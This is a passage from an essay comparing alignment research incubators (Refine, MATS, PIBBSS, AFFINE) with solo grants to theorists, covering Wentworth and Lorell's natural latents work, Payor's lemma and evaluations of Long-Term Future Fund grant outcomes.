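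One alumnus thought the most valuable part was quickly absorbing how experienced researchers see the world, which is what Shimi wanted newcomers to avoid. Whether newcomers should do this depends on what they would believe otherwise. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account of training in late 2022, describes an opening exercise in which partners had to find something about alignment they disagreed on. The writer noticed that they mostly had no views of their own to disagree with. Adopting a mentor's view gives someone in that position something definite to test, although they may never test it.

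Wentworth's training also addressed the lack of anyone to teach research, a problem of isolation that Refine handled less directly. Participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for an hour. In one exercise, one person listed proposals for solving alignment while a partner tried to break them. Another exercise gave direct practice in choosing definitions. Small groups read Andrew Critch's essay on boundaries, roughly what separates an agent from its surroundings, and wrote a mathematical definition that assumed as little as possible. The class then picked one definition, looked for mistakes in it and asked what would go wrong if people relied on it.

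The writer found the exercise very useful but could not get far with the experiments and ran out of time on several tasks. Wentworth agreed that many exercises had needed more time. He thought he had botched only one workshop, in which participants were supposed to turn an intuitive claim into a conjecture and prove it. Many only defined their concept. A conjecture also needs a claim that some further property follows from the definition, and Wentworth had not stressed this enough.

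By 2026 the programme had a theory track. In one stream, according to MATS, Abram Demski meets each participant individually for an hour a week and holds a two-hour weekly group meeting. The stream studies when one reasoning process that learns with limited computing power should come to trust another. Richard Ngo, who works on theories of many interacting agents, planned to be available in person about two days a week. MATS lets his participants choose their own topics, as long as they aim for a clear understanding of something interesting. One participant treated a person's past, present and future selves as players in a game with partly conflicting interests. Ngo's participants have about as much freedom as Refine's did, and also a mentor with a theory of his own.

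Participants still have to produce something concrete, such as a paper or a formal result, by the end of a ten-week programme. MATS acknowledges that theory takes longer and expects many participants to continue afterwards. It says it accepted about 80% of recent applicants to its extension phase. Its winter 2027 programme lasts twelve weeks and provides $6,400 a month plus free housing and meals, which is more than several theorists received on solo grants.

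### Researchers from other disciplines at PIBBSS

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, recruited more widely than Refine had, though it too had trouble attracting people from theoretical social sciences such as political theory. Its summer 2022 fellowship paired 20 researchers from fields such as neuroscience, philosophy and evolutionary biology with 14 alignment mentors for twelve weeks. Most fellows had graduate-level research experience, but only four had previously engaged with technical discussions of AI risk. The fellows joined a six-week reading group beforehand, attended two retreats and received $3,000 a month.

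PIBBSS reported that between 6 and 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research programmes. The organisers thought 12 of them would have done something substantially different without the fellowship, mainly because those people had known little or nothing about AI risk. Of 10 mentors who answered a survey, 8 said mentoring had been at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. These are the organisers' and mentors' own judgements, and making "interesting progress" is much easier than producing a radically different agenda.

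About five fellows worked on agent foundations, across four projects. Together with the projects on complex systems and digital minds, these made up just over half of the total, and about half of this group gained momentum. The organisers thought this kind of theoretical work progressed most consistently because agent foundations already shares questions and vocabulary with decision theory, information theory and other disciplines. People who tried to apply evolutionary theory to modern AI training had to invent most of the connecting concepts themselves, and those who succeeded usually already knew machine learning. This supports Shimi's wish to recruit more widely, but a newcomer's expertise has to be close enough to the problem to be useful within three months.

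The main weakness was that fellows published little before the summer ended. When a reader asked why the organisers had not linked to the research they praised, they answered that some of it was unfinished or under review, that some teams had withheld results for reasons such as the danger of spreading them, and that some projects were meant mainly to inform a mentor. They also suspected that academic careers had pushed fellows toward papers, which appear slowly, when a forum post would have brought criticism sooner. Researchers with careers outside alignment are protected from the field's fashions, but they are subject to the incentives of their own profession.

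Fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure. For later years, the organisers considered using fewer mentors, because mentors are scarce, and running a programme of six months or more for people who could already work independently. They thanked Shimi and Wentworth, among others, for their help.

### Peer tutoring at AFFINE

AFFINE went furthest in reducing the role of mentors. In spring 2026 it brought thirty people to a chateau at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, for a month of alignment theory. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* budgeted $179,520 for about 35 participants. That is roughly $5,100 each, about a month's stipend for many solo grantees. The organisers wanted people to understand the problem well enough to work on it later, and did not expect promising new research within the month.

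Mentors including Demski, Ngo and Kosoy gave talks and advice. Linsefors, from the Refine cohort, was also a mentor. Participants did most of the teaching. AFFINE built an app that collected reading and let anyone mark a topic they were willing to explain, so that others could book a session with them. The organisers thought there were too few good mentors for everyone and that following a mentor did not encourage people to take the lead. Explaining a topic also makes the tutor rethink it.

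Removing the pressure to produce results was harder than finding tutors. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge their output, but participants didn't believe them and tried to work out what they secretly wanted. Halfway through, according to a participant's comment on AFFINE, the organisers held a mandatory meeting and told everyone that they were concentrating far too much on presentable work and should stop. Stating the goal plainly eventually helped. Participants were to work on ambitious theory, with nothing experimental and nothing that anybody could finish in a month.

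A month later the organisers asked participants to rate the seminar:

| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| How strongly they would recommend it | 9.1 out of 10 |
| Effect on their understanding of the alignment problem | 8.6 out of 10 |
| Long-term effect on their mental state | 8.1 out of 10 |
| Long-term effect on their productivity | 8 out of 10 |
| Other participants they were still in contact with | 7.3 people |

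The organisers put little weight on these figures. The ratings of long-term effects are predictions, since they were made after one month. The figure for continuing contact is more useful because it counts something that had already happened, and a theorist is much better off with seven people to send a draft to than with none. The organisers preferred to cite how often people filled the whiteboards instead of writing papers. That shows participants talked a lot about theory, but not whether those conversations were any good.

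For the next seminar they want a clearer mission from the start, a curriculum that opens with the hard problems, and a named mentor each participant can go to for guidance. They also plan workshops on research skills and better matching between people who want to explain a topic and people who want to learn it. Most of all they want fewer scheduled events and more time at the whiteboard. The named mentors would partly restore the arrangement that AFFINE had tried to replace.

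Johannes C. Mayer, a theorist who later served as a mentor, had warned that the proposal did not explain how people become good at alignment research. When Mayer tried to teach it, people retreated to a manageable but unimportant problem, or to studying mathematics, because the next step in a textbook is always clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who led the programme, replied that participants first had to understand the existing work so they could see which lines of thought fail. He expected to teach research skills over the following year but did not expect most people to acquire them.

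Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, thought this learning probably takes several years, so much of the progress from a single month could be wasted without further support. He also worried that asking participants to present their work would bring back the pressure to publish. To avoid this, he suggested giving full credit to someone who presents a basic question they have kept thinking about and explains why the obvious answers don't satisfy them.

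The organisers hoped to follow the seminar with a year-long fellowship for about ten people. They estimated that the seminar alone would deliver 44% of the project's full value, and that $240,000 would also pay for a minimal fellowship and raise this to 70%. A private donor funded only the seminar. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027, still wants a longer fellowship, and is discussing a collaboration with the PIBBSS organisers.

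### What each design removes and what it adds

All four programmes reduce loneliness, but they differ in who supplies criticism, and the costs they add follow mostly from that.

| Programme | Main source of criticism | Cost of isolation it reduces most | Cost it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine | One generalist | Slow criticism of a person's own ideas | Dependence on one person's judgement |
| MATS | An established researcher | Having nobody to teach research | Imitation of the mentor, and results due within weeks |
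| PIBBSS | A mentor and people from other fields | Drift from what alignment researchers need | Incentives from academic careers |
| AFFINE | Other participants | Having nobody to explain unfamiliar ideas | Less expert correction |

Peer tutors can share a mistake, and newcomers who have read the same posts may not notice it. An established mentor will catch more errors but is less likely to question an assumption their own research depends on. Refine's generalist was supposed to avoid both problems. A funder who wants independent theorists could combine the designs, with peers for daily discussion and two or three visiting critics who disagree with one another. AFFINE came close to this with its visiting mentors, but a month is too short for a theorist to revise an idea several times in response to their criticism.

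People leaving these programmes still face a gap in income. MATS continues to support those it accepts into its extension phase, but Refine, PIBBSS and AFFINE each lasted three months or less, and participants without a job afterwards needed a grant. Those who had to apply for one during the programme had a reason to produce presentable work.

In August 2026 MATS also announced a longer programme, a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 researchers a year, with the first residents due to start in early 2027. Its Incubation track is for people founding new research agendas or organisations, and excludes anyone who wants to join or extend an existing agenda. This is close to Refine's original aim, and residents have two to eight times as long to pursue it. But applicants have to show relevant research experience or evidence of research ability, so a newcomer would first have to build a research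 record elsewhere.

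## What grant-funded theorists produced

John Wentworth has the fullest public record of any theorist on solo grants. The Long-Term Future Fund paid him at least three times between 2019 and 2022. He posted his work as he went, and several outsiders read it closely enough to find mistakes. Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Flint and Daniel Demski also had grants from the fund, but their work drew less scrutiny.

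### From bacteria to abstraction

Wentworth said in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the alignment research podcast AXRP, that two puzzles led him into this research. One concerned the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by swimming onward while the concentration rises. When it falls, the cell tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information and making decisions, but their models contain only chemical reactions, and nothing in them corresponds to a goal.

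The other puzzle came from finance. According to a group of results called coherence theorems, a trader whom nobody can trick out of money must act as if maximising a utility function. Hardly anyone can reliably take money from a financial market, yet economists had proved that a market need not have a utility function. The trades a market will accept depend on which of its members got rich earlier, so two markets holding the same shares may settle on different prices.

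Wentworth wanted mathematics that could start from a low-level description of a cell, a market or a neural network and recover its goals and its picture of the world. But people's goals concern things like apples and families, not individual atoms, so he first needed a theory of how such concepts arise. According to an early result, the Telephone Theorem, a long chain of intermediate steps will, in the long run, either preserve a piece of information perfectly or lose it completely. The fund's 2021 grant was for tools to test whether different minds arrive at the same concepts.

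### Natural latents

Wentworth's main result so far is joint work with David Lorell. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that a model uses to explain what people do observe. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural over two parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, the two parts tell you nothing more about each other.
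- **Redundancy:** you can work out the variable from either part alone.

Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If the first batch has 700 heads, you would expect about 700 in the second. But if you already know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, you learn nothing more about the second batch from the first, so the bias mediates between them. You can also estimate the bias fairly precisely from either batch alone. For a nearly fair coin, the share of heads in 1,000 flips has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.016.

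Each condition rules out something that the other allows. A full record of all 2,000 flips makes the batches independent, because it leaves nothing to predict, but you can't reconstruct it from one batch. You can work out the number seven from either batch, since it never changes, but knowing it doesn't make the batches independent.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) used this idea to ask when one mind can translate its concepts into another's. In their setup, Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. The two models make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a latent variable that, once known, makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The models may otherwise have nothing in common. The main theorem is that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, if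 and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half has a short proof. Alice can compute her variable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, and the two answers always match. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's two answers are too. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

The "only if" half uses the fact that Bob could choose X₁ itself as his latent variable. This choice is allowed because once you know X₁, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so she must be able to compute her variable from X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so she must be able to compute her variable from either one, which is the redundancy condition.

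Real concepts meet these conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell also bounded the errors, measuring them in bits of uncertainty. A yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit. In their coin example, every bias is equally likely at first, and the quantity of interest is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. Their general bound then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

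For alignment, Alice might be a person and Bob an AI. Temperature is roughly a natural latent over separate chunks of a gas. If an AI makes the same predictions about the chunks as people do, and fully explains how the chunks are connected, something inside it must determine the temperature. If the concepts people care about are like temperature, researchers could hope to find them inside the AI.

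However, a real AI is unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions, which require Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell had found a counterexample in which two agents' predictions differ only slightly but their natural latents differ a good deal. Many pairs of things have no natural latent. Even when Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, the theorem doesn't limit how hard that function is to compute.

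### What outside reviewers found

The most thorough examination of Wentworth's research is *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, March 2023), which was published before the theorem above took its present form. It divides his claims into nine parts, gives formal proofs of two of his theorems, and lists what was missing. Wentworth met the three researchers to explain his views and read a draft. Leon Lang did his share of the work as a participant in SERI MATS, so an apprenticeship programme supplied some of the criticism that a solo grant does not.

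Several of their objections were mathematical. Wentworth's results measured how much information one thing carries about another, but not how hard that information is to use. A well-encrypted message contains everything in the original but is useless without the key. The results also depended on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. If you record the position of each, you can work out the side from either one. If you instead record their centre of mass and the distance between them, as physicists often do, you can work it out only from the centre of mass.

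The theorems also mostly dealt with infinite distances, whereas useful concepts have a limited range. A gear's speed matters to somebody standing a few feet away, but not to somebody in another galaxy.

Chan and colleagues also thought Wentworth had claimed too much. He had called it "basically proven" that a short summary captures everything about a system that matters far away, but his theorems did not address how long the summary would be. He told the reviewers that one proof sketch was incorrect. His two main theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anybody formalised them. Wentworth had written that he would ignore certain subtleties and hope a mathematician would deal with them, but no mathematician had done so.

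The lack of experiments is most relevant to the grant, because the fund had paid Wentworth to develop tests of his central hypothesis, which he regarded as an empirical claim. In April, September and December 2021, he was optimistic about running experiments soon. By March 2023 there had been no major ones, and the reviewers thought that researchers who study trained networks directly were already making more progress on the question.

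Wentworth accepted much of this. The table sets out his replies and how things stood afterwards.

| Criticism in 2023 | Wentworth's reply | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems cover only infinite limits | Agreed, and was already working on it | The 2025 theorem covers finite systems and bounds the errors |
| Results ignore how a mind represents a concept | Agreed | Still open at the end of 2025 |
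| Answers depend on how one divides up the system | Disagreed, because nearness in space and time supplies a natural division | The 2025 theorem assumes that both agents agree on a division |
| Too little formal proof | Formality should wait until the definitions are right | Full proofs in 2025 |
| Few experiments | Had run simple checks on small image-recognition networks in 2022 | Still mainly theory |

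His defence of informality is reasonable up to a point, because a rigorous proof about the wrong definition wastes time. But the reviewers found mistakes and overstatements that precise writing would have exposed sooner. He also conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected when he wrote the original posts.

A researcher who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, and had studied Wentworth's work the previous year, published a harsher review the same month. The researcher concluded that Wentworth's technical ideas were oversold. One theorem worked only for infinitely many variables, so it could not explain a concept like "window", since the world contains finitely many windows.

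The same researcher refuted Wentworth's argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. The argument concerned a market of Alice and Bob, to whom a stranger offers two deals. In one, Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. In the other, their roles are reversed. The market turns down both deals because one of them objects each time, so each misses a certain gain of $2. But if Alice and Bob can make a private agreement, they will accept both deals. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

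In a comment on the review by Chan and colleagues, Kosoy wrote that the research needed more contact with learning theory. Kosoy argued that anyone who claims all minds learn the same concepts should ask which concepts a mind can learn at all, and how much data and computing power it needs to learn them.

These critics mostly objected to Wentworth's execution, and none thought he had chosen the wrong problem. Chan and colleagues called abstraction an important direction for alignment, and the MIRI researcher shared his hopes for it. A supervisor or journal referee would probably have raised these complaints about execution earlier. They describe a different problem from the drift that Daniel Eth feared in long-term independent research.

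In *The Plan* (2025), an annual update, Wentworth still hoped to understand abstraction well enough to find a suitable goal among an AI's internal concepts and point the AI at it. One reader replied that "love" and "humour" may be natural only for minds built like human ones, so an AI might not have these concepts. The physics examples don't answer this objection, because temperature does not depend on who measures it. The reader also thought Wentworth was generalising too quickly from a few examples, and suggested studying particular words in detail first.

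Other people have used the work for their own purposes. In *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a researcher learning the subject filled gaps in Wentworth and Lorell's explanations. *Abstractions are not Natural*, from November 2024, takes the opposing side and grew out of an agent foundations fellowship paid for by the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund therefore supported people on both sides of the argument.

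### A false proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell studied approximate natural latents, which are variables that make parts of the data nearly independent and can be approximately recovered from each part. They conjectured that whenever one exists, there is another that a fixed rule can compute from the data, with errors at most a constant factor larger. For example, two batches of flips of the same coin are independent given its exact bias, but neither batch determines that bias, because 700 heads in 1,000 flips fits a bias of 0.69 almost as well as 0.71. Either batch will usually determine the bias rounded to the nearest tenth. Given only the rounded bias, however, the batches are not quite independent, because both contain some information about where in that tenth the true value lies.

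They offered a bounty for a proof, then spent most of four months on the problem themselves and announced one in 2025. About six weeks after they published a key step, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who had been working through the argument in a project at the agent foundations group Dovetail, found that the step was wrong. The proof dropped a term because it was supposed to become negligible as a certain error shrank, but the probabilities in the construction shrank just as fast as the error, so it never did.

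Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, repaired part of the damage by measuring errors differently. The original measure, KL divergence, gives little weight to events that are rare in reality, even if the model thinks they are common. The Jensen-Shannon divergence penalises mistakes in both directions, and Lorell used it to prove that the step holds with errors at most five times the original total. He was unsure whether it was the right measure. A reader defended KL divergence because it measures how much accuracy is lost by predicting the world with a wrong model, and that loss is what should push minds towards good concepts.

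Gillen and Harwood then tried to prove the full conjecture but did not succeed. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples to the failed step. They also found a bug in the software they were using. They guessed that an automated theorem prover might prove the conjecture within a year or two.

In 2026 Lorell confirmed their guess by directing frontier language models for about a month. The models produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it covers any two finite observables. Another researcher, who had independently written the same conjecture in Lean, adapted the proof to that version, so the models are unlikely to have proved the wrong statement.

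The first proof gave a constant of 1,771, which is too large to be useful. If the original errors were 0.01 bits, the replacement's errors could be nearly 18 bits. Other people soon brought the constant down to 698 and then 96, which would limit the replacement's errors to about one bit. The true value cannot be below 1.948, and experiments suggest it is close to that. Nobody has yet extracted a short explanation from the proof, and Lorell declined to write it out in prose. One contributor who had spent heavily on computing for the problem did not think the problem was especially important to the wider research programme.

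Although Lorell had been Wentworth's regular collaborator throughout, people outside the partnership found the 2025 error by working through every step of the proof.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor's best-known result concerns how programs can cooperate when they can read each other's code. It is a lemma in provability logic, the study of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The lemma states that if the system proves □(□x → x) → x, where □x means "x is provable", then it also proves x. In other words, to prove x, it is enough to prove that x holds if the statement "if x is provable, then x" is provable.

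The proof uses two rules. If the system proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. If it proves both "a implies b" and a, it also proves b.

1. x → (□x → x), because something true follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by applying the two rules to line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, by joining lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by applying the first rule to line 4.
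6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, from November 2023, gives the same six steps and notes that the lemma holds in every normal modal logic, a large family of systems that includes provability logic.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that play this game by reading their opponent's code and searching for proofs about what it will do. The simplest rule is to cooperate if you can prove that your opponent will. Two programs that follow this rule cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, an older result that if a system proves □x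 → x, where □x means that x is provable in the system, it also proves x. The programs do not need identical code, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (February 2023) uses Payor's lemma to prove, in about 6 lines of logic, that a group of programs will cooperate. A proof that derives Löb's theorem first takes about 18. Let x be the statement that every program in the group cooperates. Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, reads □x → x as saying that the group is trustworthy, meaning that it cooperates if its cooperation is provable. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy. Together these rules satisfy the lemma's assumption, so the whole group cooperates.

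The rule also protects the group against a program that always defects. The other programs can then prove that x is false, so "if x is provable, then x" amounts to saying that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the other programs never find the proof they need and don't cooperate.

Real AI systems are far from this setting. A trained network's code reveals little about its behaviour, so another system could hardly prove that it will cooperate and would have to settle for a high probability. Löb's theorem fails in some theories of this kind of uncertain reasoning, which is a reason to want a proof that avoids it. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, posted in March 2023, reports a version of the lemma for probabilities under limited conditions and conjectures that others exist. A later attempt went further, although its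 writer came to think the framing was somewhat confused. Theorists were still posting about the lemma in November 2025 and March 2026.

The lemma came before Payor's Lightspeed grant. Andrew Critch publicised it on 5 February 2023, and Payor followed with *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* on 21 March, which gives five related ways for programs to cooperate. Lightspeed opened on 7 June, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, so the grant rewarded work already done and paid for later work. One reader thought academics should be able to cite the result but could not see how, since it existed only as forum posts. Payor received further funding in 2026.

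Payor is the only individual Lightspeed grantee whose theory can be matched to a grant with much confidence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists Hebbar, Jha and Fox by surname and a short project title, which is not enough to link them reliably to publications. Tamsin Leake's organisation, Orthogonal, is easier to trace. Its central proposal was to give a very capable AI a mathematically defined goal. Roughly, the AI would aim at whatever a particular person would have written if they had received a different question and had time to think. This avoids listing human values, but someone still has to define that person and that moment precisely enough for a machine.

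### Kosoy, Flint and Demski

Unlike Wentworth's early posts, Kosoy's research is formal from the start, and few people can follow it. Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete hypotheses about the world and does well if one of them is true, but the real world is too complicated for an agent to hold a hypothesis that is exactly true. An infra-Bayesian agent instead works with sets of probability distributions and chooses the action whose worst result across the set is best. It can therefore rely on the regularities it has found without assuming it knows the rest.

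This work addresses a serious gap in the theory of learning agents, and its theorems are easier to check than Wentworth's early claims. But checking them takes expert knowledge, so the fund's managers, who relied on others' opinions of the work, were poorly placed to notice if the programme went wrong. In spring 2026 Kosoy was a visiting mentor at AFFINE.

Flint's best-known contribution came in 2020, before the fund's 2021 grant. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something knocks it off course. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess fits the definition, because it will still reach the answer if you change the guess halfway through. The definition can be applied without identifying which part of the system is the optimiser, which is hard to do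 for a tree or an economy.

In 2021 Flint tried to define the accumulation of knowledge in the same spirit, but he rejected every definition he considered. Knowledge cannot just be information that one object carries about another, because a rock carries a lot of information about the sunlight that has warmed it. It also cannot be whatever leads to effective action, because a survey ship can gather knowledge of a coastline and then sink before anybody uses the map. A list of failed definitions still saves other theorists time, as Habryka had hoped when he recommended the grant, but it is hard to show a funder how much time.

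Later agent foundations research does not visibly build on the joint decision theory paper that Demski proposed in 2019. This is an ordinary outcome for a $30,000 grant under hits-based giving.

### A result that laboratories could check

Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders to support their claim that neural networks contain concepts people can recognise. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith, two of its authors, also did independent research funded by grants. The paper addresses the problem that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers learn little by inspecting neurons one at a time.

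A sparse autoencoder is a simple network trained on the internal activity of a more complex one. It rebuilds that activity from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Cunningham, Smith and their colleagues applied the method to small public language models. They had another language model describe each feature, and scored each description by how well it predicted when the feature would be active. The features scored better than individual neurons and the output of several standard methods.

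Anybody with the code and modest computing power could repeat this work with sparse autoencoders. Anthropic published a similar result within weeks, from work it had started separately, and in 2024 extracted millions of features from one of its commercial models. OpenAI did the same with GPT-4. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler techniques were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and moved effort away from the method.

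It took a year and a half for somebody to formalise Wentworth's theorems, but the comparison makes the experimenters look a little better than it should. Large companies already wanted to see inside their models and had staff ready to try the experimenters' method, while no company had a team waiting for a theory of abstraction. Anthropic's parallel work also suggests that the field would have had sparse autoencoders at about the same time without the grants. It is harder to name anybody besides Wentworth and Lorell who would have proved the natural latents theorem.

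### Who was really alone

The grants paid individuals, but most of these theorists had regular contact with somebody who understood the work.

| Theorist | Before the grant | Other support | Closest colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Data science, then a year of trying projects | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lorell, and participants he trained at MATS |
| Kosoy | Earlier work on the same agenda | MIRI | Appel |
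| Demski | MIRI's summer programmes | None known | A co-author on the proposed paper |
| Flint | About a year of independent work | None known | None who shared authorship |
| Shimi | A doctorate in distributed computing | Conjecture, later | Evan Hubinger, for about an hour a week |
| Leake | Refine | Lightspeed Grants | The Refine cohort, then colleagues at Orthogonal |
| Payor | The lemma | Donors in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round | Critch, who publicised the lemma |

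Of these seven, only Flint seems to have done the main work without a regular collaborator or mentor. Wentworth started out alone and was the sole author of his early posts, but the 2025 paper has two authors. Shimi did not want to be independent for long. The Long-Term Future Fund supported him partly because the pandemic had made it hard to find a job at an organisation, and he soon joined Conjecture.

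Co-authorship is a rough measure, since two people can write a paper together and still work alone most weeks. Flint may also have had company that the publications don't show. The table also reflects how the fund chose people, since applicants whom no researcher knew were less likely to get a grant and so appear in it.

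## Comparing the results of grants and incubators

A few well-documented careers cannot show how often solo grants work, because the people who produced nothing are the hardest to find. Estimating a success rate requires looking up every grantee, which one person has done for the Long-Term Future Fund's early years.

### What became of the early grants

Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, evaluated the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grants after the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum and consulted few other people, aiming to get 80% of the value of an evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

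| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. He was partly disappointed, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving. The results in his table are slightly better than his summary, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) doing at least as well as expected. Those 11 received 41% of the money. The share of successful grants could be as high as 74% if all six grants he could learn little about went well. Those six were the largest on average, so little is known about what more than a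 third of the money achieved.

At first he was inclined to count grantees with no visible output as failures, but when he contacted some of them, he found that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Someone searching online could not tell a theorist who spent a year on definitions and posted none of them from one who gave up.

Sempere published only two of his individual assessments. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, averaged about 20,000 views per video before he received $39,000, and the nine videos he made afterwards averaged 107,000. A community centre in Moscow used its $50,000 to stay open until 2020 and then became financially independent. Both grants are easier to assess than grants for theory, because an outsider can count views and events. The April 2019 round also paid for theoretical work, such as Anand Srinivasan's attempt to formalise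 perceptual complexity. The Long-Term Future Fund expected researchers at MIRI to judge the work from another grant in that round, on what biology might teach about safe AI, and a web search would find their assessment only if they published it.

Sempere's most useful finding is that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seem to have performed significantly better. He published no figures for this, so readers can't tell how much better they did or whether this held for the theorists. He shared his full list of assessments only with some of the fund's managers, because a mistaken verdict could hurt the person assessed. That was considerate, but it prevents others from checking his ratings or counting the theory grants separately.

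Nobody has repeated the exercise for later grants. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* assessed the fund to advise donors, based on about ten researcher-days of work per organisation. It concluded that the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but should record its reasoning better and answer applicants faster. These findings don't cover what the grantees went on to do. Giving What We Can's *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed re-evaluating the fund among its next priorities, but the fund closed before that happened.

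The fund's managers published outcomes for only a few grants. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) describe several in detail in *May 2023 to March 2024* and warn that these are unlikely to be representative of the average grant. The fund paid 141 grants in those months, but 25 grantees had asked for anonymity and another 13 for no public report at all, so an outsider repeating Sempere's search on that period would also find gaps.

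### Refine's zero and the fund's 48%

Refine's score of 0 out of 5 looks terrible next to 11 out of 23, but the two scores have little in common.

| | Sempere's evaluation | Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as success | Doing at least as well as expected | Having a radically different research agenda |
| Judge | An outsider with a search engine | The organiser |
| Time allowed | Two years or more | Three months and a few weeks |
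| People | Applicants the fund had picked, often with a record | People picked mainly for resourcefulness |
| Work | Anything from videos to mathematics | Conceptual alignment research |

Most of the gap disappears under an easier definition of success. Refine would score two or three out of five by the target Shimi first announced, which was to produce a research bet worth funding. Programmes that report their own results often use an even easier measure. For example, Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety. Shimi expected most or all of Refine's participants to make relevant contributions to the field, and at least three have stayed active in it: Leake, Linsefors and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory.

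Judging the fund's grantees by Refine's own target would be just as unfair. The fund did not give Miles $39,000, for example, in the hope that he would invent a new approach to alignment.

The time allowed before judging results matters at least as much. Wentworth received his first grant in late 2019, and the full proof of the main natural latents theorem came in 2025. Anyone who had evaluated his work after three months, as Shimi evaluated Refine, would have had no results to record.

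There is also no neutral judge. Programme organisers want their programmes to look good, although Shimi criticised his own more harshly than anyone else did. Fund managers have opinions too. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka says he has been on a "crusade against incubators" for years and estimates that he has advised about two dozen people not to start one. He was talking about incubators in general and made an exception for the project under discussion. Few people know more about solo grants than he does, but he would start a comparison with his mind partly made up.

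Experts can also disagree about the value of a finished result that anyone can reproduce. The fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and Zhang praised the work on sparse autoencoders by Smith's team as part of one of the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in AI safety objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic's parallel work was worth much more because, unlike the independent work, it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found the argument plausible and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. Experts would presumably find it harder to agree on the worth of a theorem about agents.

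### How many people a test would need

Even without these differences, five people would be too few to say much. If a programme's true success rate is *p*, the chance that all five participants fail is (1 − *p*)⁵. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 45%, so at the usual 95% level, 0 successes out of 5 is compatible with any true rate up to about 45%. If the true rate were 10%, which would be excellent for producing new research agendas, 59% of cohorts of five would have no successes.

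The comparison with the fund is weak even on its own terms. If the 11 successes were distributed at random among Refine's five participants and Sempere's 23 grants, all five Refine participants would miss out about 6% of the time, which is unlikely but well short of remarkable.

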